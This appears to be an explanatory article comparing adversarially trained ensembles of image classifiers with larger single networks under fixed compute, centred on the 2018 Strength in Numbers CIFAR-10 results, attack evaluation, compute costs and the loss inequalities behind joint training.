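# Adversarially trained ensembles versus larger single networks under a fixed compute budget

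## What does a defender's compute budget buy?

An adversarially trained ensemble is a group of neural networks that classify each input together and have been trained on inputs altered to fool them. The aim is a classifier that is harder to attack. Each extra network takes memory and computing time that the developer could instead use for one larger network, which also tends to be harder to fool than a small one. *Strength in Numbers*, a DeepMind paper by Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), compared the two options and reported that two networks trained as a single model beat one network of about the same total size. How widely that result applies depends on what counts as an attack, how the two networks learn, and which resource the defender is short of.

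### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it formally for a classifier that scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. If the classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c, an altered image z is an adversarial example when some class other than c has the highest score, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is still a valid image.

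The number ε limits how much an attacker may change an image. Most work on the question measures the change with the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The usual limit there is 8/255, so an attacker may change all 3,072 numbers that make up an image, but none by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

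To find a damaging change, the attacker turns the training procedure around. Training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the true class y a low probability. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

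Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the sign keeps only its direction for each pixel, α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. The attack normally starts from a random point within the limit. The fast gradient sign method, which is older and weaker, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and can compute these gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but can often build adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an example made against one model to fool another. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues measured both kinds of attack on a defended CIFAR-10 network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The network's clean accuracy, on unaltered images, was 87.3%. Its robust accuracy,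 on images attacked within the limit, was 64.2% when seven PGD steps ran on an independently trained copy and 50.0% when they ran on the network itself. With twenty white-box steps, robust accuracy fell to 45.8%.

That last drop matters for everything that follows. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack may find examples that a weaker one missed. The worst case is gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found it in networks trained on single-step attacks. The loss had become so sharply curved near the data that a single gradient was a poor guide, yet examples transferred from undefended models still fooled these networks. (Despite its name, the remedy they proposed trains one network, on examples borrowed from several fixed ones. It is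 a different method from training an ensemble.)

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to address this problem. It is a fixed suite of four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and maximise different losses, another white-box attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower. AutoAttack has since become the standard test, so earlier results based on PGD alone deserve some caution.

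The main defence is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, with δ as the perturbation, and the outer part is ordinary training on the altered images. In practice, for each batch of images, the developer runs a few PGD steps against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images. Grefenstette and colleagues add the loss on the clean images as a second term. A popular variant called TRADES compares the network's outputs on the clean and altered versions of each image.

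Mądry and colleagues also found why network size matters for robustness. A boundary that keeps a whole box of pixel values around each image on the correct side is more complicated than one that only separates the images. When trained against PGD, their smallest networks sometimes predicted the same class for every image, though networks of the same size learned well from clean images. Loss under attack fell steadily as the networks grew larger.

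### Ensembles and the ways to train them

An ensemble runs k networks, its members, on the same input and averages their outputs. Each network's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The developer can average the members' probabilities, or average their logits and then apply softmax. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that averaging logits picks the same class as a geometric mean of the members' probabilities.

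Averaging the members' probabilities can give a different answer from averaging their logits. Suppose three members must decide between cat and dog, and they give cat 99%, 20% and 20%. The averaged probability of cat is 46%, so the ensemble answers dog. Averaging the logits gives cat about 65%, because the first member's near-certainty counts for much more on the logit scale. *E-SMAD* (2026), a recent ensemble defence, averages logits to keep the relative size of the members' scores. Grefenstette and colleagues averaged probabilities in their main experiments. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) calls averaging probabilities the more natural strategy because probabilities, unlike logits, share a common scale.

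Training is where the larger difference lies. Write mᵢ for member i. Jeffares and colleagues distinguish an independent objective, the average of the members' separate losses, from a joint objective, the loss of their averaged output. Under attack, each gains an inner maximisation:

independent: the average over i of [ max over δᵢ of L(mᵢ(x + δᵢ), y) ]

joint: max over δ of L( the average over i of mᵢ(x + δ), y )

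Independent adversarial training computes a separate perturbation δᵢ against each member and averages the members' outputs only at test time. The members differ because they started from different random weights. Joint adversarial training computes one perturbation against the average output and updates all members on the loss of that average. It therefore trains against the same attack that a white-box attacker will later run. It also puts less pressure on each member to be robust on its own, since a perturbation that fools one member does little harm if the average stays correct.

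Sequential training, or boosting, adds members one at a time. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes an algorithm in which the developer crafts each perturbation against the combined scores of all members so far, including the newest, and then updates only the newest.

### Which compute?

"Compute" covers at least three budgets, which do not always rise together. The first is parameters, which determine how much memory the finished model takes; training needs further memory for gradients and each layer's intermediate results. The second is training FLOPs (floating-point operations), which are used once. The third is FLOPs per prediction, which are used again for every input while the model is in service. A defender who has a large cluster for training but must deploy on a small device cares mostly about FLOPs per prediction, and this is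 also where ensembles are criticised most. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, consider the added computation at inference a serious limit on using ensembles in real-time settings. A randomised ensemble is designed to avoid this increase. It stores k members but runs only one, chosen at random, for each prediction, so memory grows with k while FLOPs per prediction do not.

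A convenient unit of compute is the forward pass, the arithmetic needed to run one network once on one batch. An ordinary training iteration takes about three units, one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass, because the backward pass computes gradients for both each layer's inputs and its weights. A PGD step needs no weight gradients, so its backward pass takes only about one unit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used these values to itemise the compute for an adversarial training iteration with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss.

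| Part of one training iteration | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Clean outputs needed by the attack | none | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps, at one forward and one backward pass each | none | 20 |
| Forward passes for the loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass to the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total, in forward passes | 3 | 27 |

The last backward pass counts double because the loss involves both the clean and the altered batch. The total is equivalent to 27 forward passes, nine times the compute of ordinary training, and Bartoldson and colleagues got the same figure with a software FLOP counter. Stalder and colleagues still use the ninefold figure in 2026. The same counting method applies to language models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) puts a forward pass plus a backward pass to the input at about 4ND FLOPs for N parameters and D tokens,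 compared with the usual 6ND for a full training pass.

Other recipes need somewhat less compute. Training only on the altered images, with K attack steps, takes about as much compute as 2K + 3 forward passes, or 23 for ten steps. This agrees with the count in *SORA* (2026), where ten-step training needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch and the single-step methods need two of each. Adding a separate loss on clean images raises the total to 2K + 6. The attack uses most of the compute in every case, so halving the number of steps frees nearly enough for a second member, but means training against a weaker attack.

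### What k members cost

An ensemble of k members has k times the parameters of one member and needs k forward passes for each prediction. Training the members independently takes 27k forward passes per iteration, because each member has its own attack and its own update. Joint training also takes 27k, because every step of its single attack must pass through all k members. Averaging the outputs adds almost no compute. An ensemble of two therefore takes 54 forward passes per iteration, eighteen times as many as ordinary training of one network.

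Independent and joint training differ mainly in memory and scheduling. A developer can train independent members one after another on a machine that holds only one, or all at once on k machines that never communicate, and can add another member later without changing the existing ones. Joint training needs all k members in memory together. If they are spread over several machines, those machines must exchange data twice in every PGD step, first the outputs to form the average and then the pixel gradients to form the next perturbation. The amounts are small on CIFAR-10 (ten numbers per image, then 3,072), but the exchanges cannot overlap, because each step starts from the perturbation that the previous one produced. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) makes this point about PGD in general, and reports an estimated 13.4 seconds per epoch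 (one pass through the training set) with three attack steps and roughly 110 seconds with forty.

Zhang and colleagues object that training all members simultaneously takes huge memory and computational resources. Boosting does use less memory, but it takes more computation if each attack runs through every member built so far, as their algorithm specifies. With ten PGD steps, member t then needs about 20t + 3 forward passes per iteration, which adds up to 315 for five members. Training five members jointly needs 115, with the same number of steps and the same length of training.

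The alternative to an ensemble is a single network with the same total number of parameters, usually made by widening the layers. A convolutional layer has a small filter for every pair of input and output channels, so doubling the channels throughout a network quadruples its weights. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced the networks that most of these experiments use, written WRN-depth-width, and notes that both parameters and computation grow with the square of the width. At depth 40, widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters.

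Matching k members therefore means multiplying the width by √k. For two copies of WRN-28-10, which has 36.5 million parameters, the matching single network has a width of about 14. Grefenstette and colleagues used 15, which by the square rule gives 2.25 times the original's parameters, about an eighth more than their two-member ensemble, a small mismatch that favours the single network.

| Purchase | Parameters | Forward cost per prediction | Cost of a training iteration | Networks in memory while training |
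|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 1 | 27 | one |
| k members, independent | k | k | 27k | one at a time, if need be |
| k members, joint | k | k | 27k | all k |
| One network, √k times wider | about k | about k | about 27k | one, about k times larger |

*Parameters are relative to one member; costs are in forward passes of one member, with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss.*

Because parameters and arithmetic grow together as a network widens, matching an ensemble and a wide network on one budget roughly matches them on all three. They can still differ in memory use and running time. The intermediate results stored during training grow in proportion to width, so they take about √k times as much memory in the wide network as in one ensemble member, and k times as much in an ensemble trained jointly. Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained a wide 40-layer network eight times faster than a thin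 1,001-layer one with a similar number of parameters, because graphics processors handle a few large operations better than many small ones.

### Why longer training is no substitute

Training FLOPs equal the FLOPs per iteration multiplied by the number of iterations, so instead of training an ensemble or a larger network, a defender could train one small network for k times as long. With a fixed set of images, this tends to cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls during training while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

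Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues. Robust accuracy against a ten-step attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Ordinary training seldom shows such a decline, which is why developers are used to training for as long as their compute budget allows. Rice and colleagues found that larger networks overfit in the same way, but that their peak robust accuracy keeps rising with size. Adding parameters therefore improved robustness, while continuing to train on the same images eventually reduced it.

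Stopping training early takes little compute and recovered nearly all the lost robust accuracy. A smaller network reached 53.1% when training stopped at the peak of robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images, compared with 53.3% at its best checkpoint. More data helps too, and Bartoldson and colleagues generated hundreds of millions of synthetic images so that their networks would rarely train on the same one twice.

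Overfitting can distort comparisons between methods. Rice and colleagues showed that plain adversarial training, stopped early, reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. The newer method's apparent advantage therefore came from when training stopped. For a single ResNet-18, a common small network, Zhang and colleagues report that the best checkpoint beats the last by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10. The gap between an ensemble and a wide network can be smaller than that, so if a study lets one overfit for longer than the other, the difference it measures may come from the training schedule.

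## What did the 2018 experiment compare, and what did it find?

Grefenstette and colleagues wanted to know whether extra computation at run time could make predictions more robust to attack. They had in mind safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, where an operator might accept slower predictions if they were safer. An operator could use the extra computation to run a larger network, the same network several times, or an ensemble, and the experiment covers the larger network and the ensemble. It varied the number of networks, the width of each, and whether the networks received adversarial training together, separately or not at all. Every network had the same number of training steps and the same learning rates.

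The paper, by Grefenstette and colleagues, is a preprint, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists no conference or journal for it. ICLR 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected it, according to review records that the GitHub user shaohua0116 compiled in *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2019 OpenReview Data*. Three reviewers gave it scores of 5, 6 and 4 out of ten. Its average of 5.0 was slightly above the 4.7 average for rejected papers and well below the 6.6 average for accepted ones. The records don't include the reviewers' reasons, so the scores are not evidence against any particular result.

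### The training algorithm

The algorithm works with the members' average prediction:

p̄(x) = ( m₁(x) + … + mₖ(x) ) / k

Grefenstette and colleagues also tried a gating network, an extra network that weights the members differently for each input, and found that it performed about as well as the plain average. They kept the average. Each training iteration then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 training images x with their labels y.
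2. Add a little random noise to each image. This is the attack's starting point, x̃₀.
3. Run the batch through all k members, average their probabilities, and compute the loss of that average. Take one PGD step on the pixels to raise that loss.
4. Repeat step 3 until the attack has taken seven steps, which gives the attacked images x̃₇.
5. Run both the clean and the attacked batch through all members, and update the weights θᵢ of every member to lower the combined loss of the average:

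θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · ∇ of [ L( p̄(x), y ) + ρ · L( p̄(x̃₇), y ) ] with respect to θᵢ

Here η is the learning rate and ρ sets how much the attacked images count relative to the clean ones. In the experiments ρ was 1, so both counted equally. Step 2 adds random noise because a network could otherwise memorise the training images and flatten or distort its gradients at those points, which would make the attack less effective without making the network any safer.

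Grefenstette and colleagues describe the objective in words as "the mean of the loss over the k models", but their equation and algorithm both use the loss of the mean. The wording could mislead a reader who wants to reproduce the experiment, because the two quantities differ. If two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the mean of their losses is about 0.65, while the loss of their mean probability, 0.6, is about 0.51. Training on the mean of the losses would push each member to be right by itself. They almost certainly trained on the loss of the mean, since the equation and algorithm agree with each other and with their repeated statement that they treat the ensemble as a single model.

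The algorithm does not force the members to differ. They share an architecture and see the same images in the same batches, so only their random starting weights set them apart. Grefenstette and colleagues justify this with a loose Bayesian argument. The best possible prediction would average the predictions from every setting of the weights, giving more influence to settings that the training data make more plausible. Training several networks from random starting points gives a rough sample of the plausible settings, so averaging their outputs approximates the ideal prediction. This argument applies equally to members trained separately, so it cannot explain why joint training would do better.

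Each member needs about 20 forward passes per iteration by the counting method introduced earlier, given seven attack steps and a loss on both clean and attacked images. A jointly trained pair needs about 40. The single network that Grefenstette and colleagues compared with the pair needs about 45 because it is slightly larger than the two members combined.

### A different method with nearly the same name

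Tramèr and colleagues proposed a remedy for gradient masking that they called "ensemble adversarial training." In single-step adversarial training, the strength of the attack depends on the network being trained, so the network can lower its loss by weakening the attack instead of becoming more robust. Ensemble adversarial training still trains a single network, but it takes some of the attacks from a few fixed networks that others have already trained in the ordinary way. The network in training cannot weaken those attacks. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues pick at random either one of the fixed networks or the network in training, compute a single-step attack against it, and replace half of the batch with the attacked images.

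Unlike joint training, this method can use less compute than ordinary adversarial training with the same attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a developer can compute the fixed networks' attacks for the whole training set once, in advance. With n sources in rotation, only one batch in n then needs a fresh attack. Predictions take no more compute than before.

They tested their method on ImageNet, a dataset of much larger photographs, with a perturbation limit of 16/256. They transferred attacks from source networks not used in training and recorded the highest error rate that any of these attacks caused in each trained network. For the Inception ResNet v2 architecture, this worst-case error was 44.4% without a defence, 34.5% after ordinary single-step adversarial training, and 27.0% after their method. Error on clean images was about 20% in all three cases. The network placed first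 among 70 submissions in the first round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, with a score of 95.3%.

These results apply only to attackers who do not have the network's weights. Tramèr and colleagues found that their networks resisted white-box attacks of more than one step no better than networks from ordinary single-step training, one of which had been fooled on 58.3% of images by a two-step attack. For the Inception v3 architecture, adding a third fixed network to the rotation reduced worst-case error under transferred attacks only from 34.0% to 33.4%, while error under a single-step white-box attack rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. They concluded that the main benefit came from separating the attack from the network in training, and that a greater variety of attacks added little.

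The protection against transfer also weakened over time. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that a newer transfer attack had reduced their best ImageNet network to 22% accuracy, and that multi-step adversarial training had superseded their results. Grefenstette and colleagues used multi-step attacks, so we can infer very little about one method from evidence about the other.

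### The classifiers in the comparison

The building block of the 2018 experiment is a Wide ResNet of depth 28 and width 10, with about 36.5 million parameters. Grefenstette and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 in several arrangements:

- SingleAdv is one such network with adversarial training.
- DoubleAdv is one adversarially trained network with width 15 instead of 10.
- Ensemble2Adv is two networks of width 10, trained jointly with the algorithm above. Ensemble4Adv has four.
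- Separate2Adv is two copies of SingleAdv that never met during training. Their probabilities are averaged only at test time.
- Baseline, Ensemble2 and Ensemble4 are one, two and four networks with no adversarial training.

Separate2Adv is the most useful of these for understanding the result. It has the same structure and size as Ensemble2Adv and takes the same amount of compute to run, so any difference between the two must come from training.

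Grefenstette and colleagues repeatedly evaluated each classifier during training by attacking its current version on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 8/255. They used two white-box attacks. The first, which was also the training attack, is the sign-based procedure that Mądry and colleagues call PGD. The second, which the 2018 paper calls PGD, replaces the fixed step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. They ran this second attack for 5 and 20 steps throughout training, and later ran both attacks for 500 steps on selected versions. They trained each classifier three times from different random seeds and averaged the evaluation curves.

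### Results

| Classifier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 20 steps, best checkpoint | 20 steps, end of training | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 95% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| Ensemble2 | 2 | 95% | 38% | 30% | 2% |
| Ensemble4 | 4 | 93% | 43% | 34% | not given |
| SingleAdv | 1 | 84% | 45% | 43% | 44% |
| DoubleAdv | about 2.25 | 85% | 47% | 44% | 47% |
| Separate2Adv | 2 | not given | not given | not given | 47% |
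| Ensemble2Adv | 2 | 87% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Ensemble4Adv | 4 | 88% | 52% | 53% | not given |

*Parameters are relative to one network of width 10. The attack is the Adam version of PGD. Clean accuracy and the 500-step results are for the best checkpoint; the end-of-training column averages the last ten evaluations.*

After 500 attack steps, the jointly trained pair classified 52% of the test images correctly, compared with 47% for the single wide network, which had slightly more parameters. The pair was also more accurate on clean images, by 2 percentage points over DoubleAdv and 3 over SingleAdv. All the adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate on clean images than the undefended ones, which classified 93% to 95% of them correctly.

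Averaging two separately trained robust networks raised accuracy from 44%, the SingleAdv result, to 47%, exactly as much as widening the single network did. Joint training added 5 more points. Averaging separately trained networks therefore gave 3 of the 8 points that separate the joint pair from SingleAdv, without the memory demands of joint training. These results support a milder claim than the one in the abstract, where Grefenstette and colleagues write that robustness comes from adversarially training the ensemble "rather than the ensembling of adversarially trained models".

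The four defenses rank in the same order under the sign-based attack. After 500 steps, SingleAdv kept 46% accuracy, DoubleAdv 47%, the separate pair 49% and the joint pair 55%. The separate pair's 2-point lead over the wide network, DoubleAdv, is too small to conclude much from, but neither attack's results suggest that a defender who cannot train jointly would do worse with two networks than with one wide one.

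The undefended ensembles show how badly a short attack can mislead. At 20 steps and the best checkpoint, four ordinary networks kept 43% accuracy, only 2 points below SingleAdv, and two ordinary networks kept 38%. A reader might conclude that averaging alone gives most of the benefit of adversarial training at a fraction of the training cost. But 500 steps took the undefended pair down to 2%. (Grefenstette and colleagues did not publish a 500-step figure for the undefended four.)

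The black-box test had already produced evidence that the white-box attack was too weak. Grefenstette and colleagues prepared adversarial examples against two other undefended networks, then showed the same images to every classifier. The undefended pair classified only 22% of them correctly, compared with 38% under the 20-step white-box attack. An attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who does not, so the white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples that existed. The defended classifiers showed the expected pattern, with 81% to 86% accuracy on the prepared images and much lower accuracy under white-box attack.

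Running the attack longer changed the defended classifiers' accuracy little. To the nearest point, the joint pair fell from 56% at 5 steps to 52% at 20, and the wide network, DoubleAdv, fell from 48% to 47%. Both figures were the same at 500 steps. The pair's larger drop is a reason to want tougher attacks than these. The paper's appendix contains a few, but AutoAttack did not exist yet.

A few figures in the paper's text do not match its tables. For example, Grefenstette and colleagues write that the joint pair leads the undefended pair by 29 points under the 20-step attack, but their tables show a lead of 14 points at the best checkpoint and 22 at the end of training. This does not affect the main comparison, because the leads they report over SingleAdv (7 points) and DoubleAdv (5 points) match the tables. At 500 steps, the joint pair still leads the undefended pair by 50 points.

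### How much weight the design can bear

The results come from one dataset, one family of architectures and one perturbation limit, so the paper alone gives no reason to expect a 5-point gain on larger images or with other networks. Such a narrow scope was normal for the field in 2018.

With 10,000 test images and accuracy near 50%, the standard error from the choice of images is about half a point, so the joint pair's 5-point lead is not an accident of which images were in the test set. The effect of variation between training runs is harder to judge, because Grefenstette and colleagues trained three runs per classifier but published only the averages. They also do not state whether the 500-step results average three runs or come from one. If two runs of the same classifier typically differ by half a point, the whole ranking holds. If they differ by 2 points, the joint pair's lead probably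 survives, but the 3-point gains from widening and from separate averaging become doubtful.

Another problem is that Grefenstette and colleagues picked the best checkpoints by their accuracy on the test set. The highest score from around a thousand evaluations will be partly luck, so every number in the best-checkpoint column is likely to be a little too high. A developer would normally set aside some training images for this choice, as Rice and colleagues later did.

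The paper's main claim looks weaker when the models are compared at their best checkpoints. At the end of training, the joint pair led DoubleAdv, the wide single network, by 8 points under the 20-step attack (52% against 44%). At the best checkpoints it led by 5, because DoubleAdv had been 3 points better at its peak than at the end, while the pair had lost nothing. The paper describes the robustness of the adversarially trained models as stable throughout training, but this is not quite true of the single networks, which seem to have suffered mild robust overfitting. The 5-point lead is the fairer figure because it excludes DoubleAdv's decline after its peak.

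The training schedule was long enough for overfitting to occur. Grefenstette and colleagues trained for 500,000 iterations, or 1,280 passes through the training set. They cut the learning rate after 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 iterations, each time to a fifth of its previous value, and then kept it constant, so more than four fifths of the training was at the lowest rate. They say they used the extra iterations because the objective was harder. However, Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy peaks soon after the first learning rate cut and then declines.

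The single networks might have done better with a different training recipe. SingleAdv was a fair baseline at the time, since it roughly matches the network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, which kept 45.8% accuracy against a twenty-step attack. But when Rice and colleagues stopped training a single network near its peak accuracy under attack, it reached 56.8% against a ten-step attack, higher than anything in the 2018 table. The comparison is loose, because the attacks differ and Rice and colleagues trained without a separate loss on clean images. Still, changing the recipe appears to affect accuracy at least as much as choosing the joint pair over the wide network. It is unclear whether the joint pair would have improved by the same amount.

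DoubleAdv is the only single network in the paper that roughly matches an ensemble in size. Grefenstette and colleagues widened it and did not try a deeper one. They also tested only one budget, roughly 73 million parameters for the two-network ensemble and 82 million for the wide network. With a budget of 10 million parameters, the two members would be much smaller, and Mądry and colleagues found small networks the hardest to train against attacks.

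Going from two jointly trained members to four doubled the compute but left accuracy under the 20-step attack at 52% at the best checkpoint, with a 1-point gain at the end of training. Accuracy rose by 2 points against a weaker, 5-step version of the attack and by 1 point on clean images. The second member had added 7 points over SingleAdv, so returns appear to fall steeply. However, the experiment included no single network as large as the four-member ensemble, which has 146 million parameters. Matching that would take a width of about 20. Without that network, it is unclear from these results whether a defender with four times the baseline budget should train four members, two larger ones, or one very wide network. Grefenstette and colleagues left this question open and named larger ensembles with a controlled parameter count as the next thing to study.

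They did not measure running time, memory or FLOPs either, although the trade-off between robustness and computation is in the paper's title. They used the number of parameters as a proxy for all three, which is reasonable for networks of the same depth but leaves out the extra memory that joint training needs.

The joint and separate pairs differ in both the perturbation that their members face and the loss that they learn from. An experiment could separate these effects, for example by attacking the average but updating each member on its own loss on the attacked images. Grefenstette and colleagues did not run one, so the 5 points that joint training added could come from the shared attack, the shared loss, or both.

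## Why would training the whole ensemble beat combining members that are already robust?

In the 2018 experiment, two networks trained together were 5 points more accurate under attack than two trained apart, possibly because members trained apart learn to resist some attacks that would never fool their averaged output.

### Three losses in order

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives the true class. This function is convex, which means that its value at the average of several probabilities is never higher than the average of its values at each one. For an ensemble with average output p̄, it follows that:

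max over δ of L( p̄(x + δ), y )

≤ max over δ of [ the average over i of L( mᵢ(x + δ), y ) ]

≤ the average over i of [ max over δᵢ of L( mᵢ(x + δᵢ), y ) ]

Joint training minimises the ensemble's loss under the worst shared perturbation, while independent training minimises the average of the members' losses, each under its own worst perturbation. The first quantity is never larger than the second. Cross-entropy is convex, so under any one perturbation the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the members' losses, and this remains true when each side is evaluated at its worst shared perturbation. That average can only stay the same or rise if the attacker may pick a separate perturbation for each member. The same argument applies to an ensemble that averages logits, since cross-entropy is convex in the logits too.

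Suppose that two members must choose between two classes and the attacker has only two perturbations available. The members give the true class these probabilities:

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Member 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The attacker can fool either member but not their average, which stays above one half. The average's worst-case loss is −ln 0.55, or 0.60. Under either perturbation, the members' losses are 1.61 and 0.11, with a mean of 0.86. If each member faces its own worst perturbation, the mean loss is 1.61.

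The difference between 0.60 and 0.86 comes from disagreement between the members. For a fixed perturbation, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of their true-class probabilities, so it is zero when the members agree. Disagreement alone does not improve the ensemble, because jointly trained members can shift their outputs in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged (learner collusion). The difference between 0.86 and 1.61 comes from perturbations that do not transfer between members, and it is zero if a single perturbation is the worst one for every member.

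Independent training would keep changing both members to reduce the loss of 1.61, even though no available attack fools the pair. Joint training can instead use that capacity on images where the pair is still vulnerable. This could matter most for small networks, which have little capacity to spare.

The joint loss also better predicts whether an attack will succeed. A classifier that misclassifies an image gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, about 0.69. If the worst-case loss of the average is below 0.69, no permitted perturbation can fool the ensemble on that image. In the example, 0.60 is below this threshold, while 0.86 and 1.61 are above it.

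With perfect optimisation, joint training would therefore reach a worst-case loss on the training images at least as low as independent training could. Real training doesn't guarantee this, because PGD only estimates the worst perturbation and the weights may settle in a poor solution. Robust overfitting can also undo any gain on new images.

The inequality also does not explain why an ensemble would beat one larger network, because adversarial training of a single network minimises the worst-case loss of the output the defender will use, as joint training does. Zhang and colleagues found in their own tests that their boosted ensembles outperformed larger networks, but they leave the explanation to future work.

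### Do separately trained members share their weaknesses?

If one perturbation fools all the members, averaging them achieves little. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) indicates how often this happens on CIFAR-10. Four ResNet-18 networks, adversarially trained independently, kept between 48.2% and 48.8% accuracy when attacked one at a time. When the attacker had to use one perturbation against all four, their weighted average accuracy was 51.4%. Requiring a shared perturbation therefore raised accuracy by about 3 points, and by 3 to 4 points for five networks of two smaller types.

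Even this may be an overestimate, because a perturbation that works on several networks is harder to find. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to attack four adversarially trained ResNet-18s at once. An attack that weighted the members' losses equally fooled 48.8% of them on average, and fooled all four on 28% of images. The paper's own attack, TA-MOO, raised these figures to 57.3% and 41%. An attack on a single ResNet-18 trained the same way fooled it on 57.9% of images. The comparison is rough, since the four networks differ by several points, but it suggests that separately trained networks share most of their weaknesses. That would explain why averaging such networks added only 3 points in 2018. Joint training could do better by producing members that share fewer weaknesses.

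### A lower loss can come with more errors

The inequality ranks losses, and a defender cares about accuracy. Suppose that three members face three images, again with two classes, and that the attack on each image drives a different member's true-class probability down to 0.1 while leaving the other two at 0.6:

| Attacked image | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
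| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.43 |

Each member misclassifies one of the three images, and their average misclassifies all three. The inequality still holds, because the average has a loss of 0.84 and the members have a mean loss of 1.11. Averaging fails here because each member is very confident on the image it gets wrong and barely confident on the two it gets right. A majority vote would classify all three altered images correctly.

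No ensemble whose members have these error rates could do worse. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2020) proves that a perturbation that fools the average of two members must fool at least one of them, because if both rank the true class first, so does their average. The same reasoning works for any number of members, so the ensemble's error rate cannot exceed the sum of its members' error rates, which is exactly 100% in this example.

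Dbouk and Shanbhag likewise write that averaging carries no worst-case guarantee, even if every member is robust. Their proof uses two linear classifiers on a plane and two points that both belong to class 1. A positive score means class 1. At the point (−1, 2), one classifier gives a score of +1 and the other −3. At (−1, −2), the scores are swapped. Each classifier is right about one point, but the average score is −1 at both, so the ensemble is wrong about both. It fails even without an attack, so the example shows a weakness of averaging in general.

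Dbouk and Shanbhag average raw scores, while the 2018 experiment averaged probabilities. The ensemble in the example is wrong under either method. If the scores are treated as logits, with the opposite score for the other class, the correct member gives the true class a probability of 0.88 and the wrong member gives it 0.002. Their average is 0.44, below the 0.5 needed for a correct classification.

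"No guarantee" here means that the averaged ensemble can do worse than its worst member. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that this cannot happen when the defender runs one member at random. The averaged ensemble's error rate still cannot exceed the sum of its members' error rates, so two members that each err on 10% of attacked images form an ensemble that errs on at most 20%. But robust networks on CIFAR-10 err on about half of attacked images, so the limit for two of them is close to 100%, too high to be useful. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that their result does not make averaged ensembles inherently more vulnerable.

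Whether averaging helps therefore depends on whether members are more confident when they are right. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, in effect assume that they are. They study "ambiguous pairs", which are two nearby inputs from different classes. They assume that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network classifies one input correctly with a score above a threshold and wrongly gives the other the same label with a score below it. Under this and other assumptions, including a limit on the curvature of the loss, they prove that two averaged networks have fewer expected errors on such pairs than one network.

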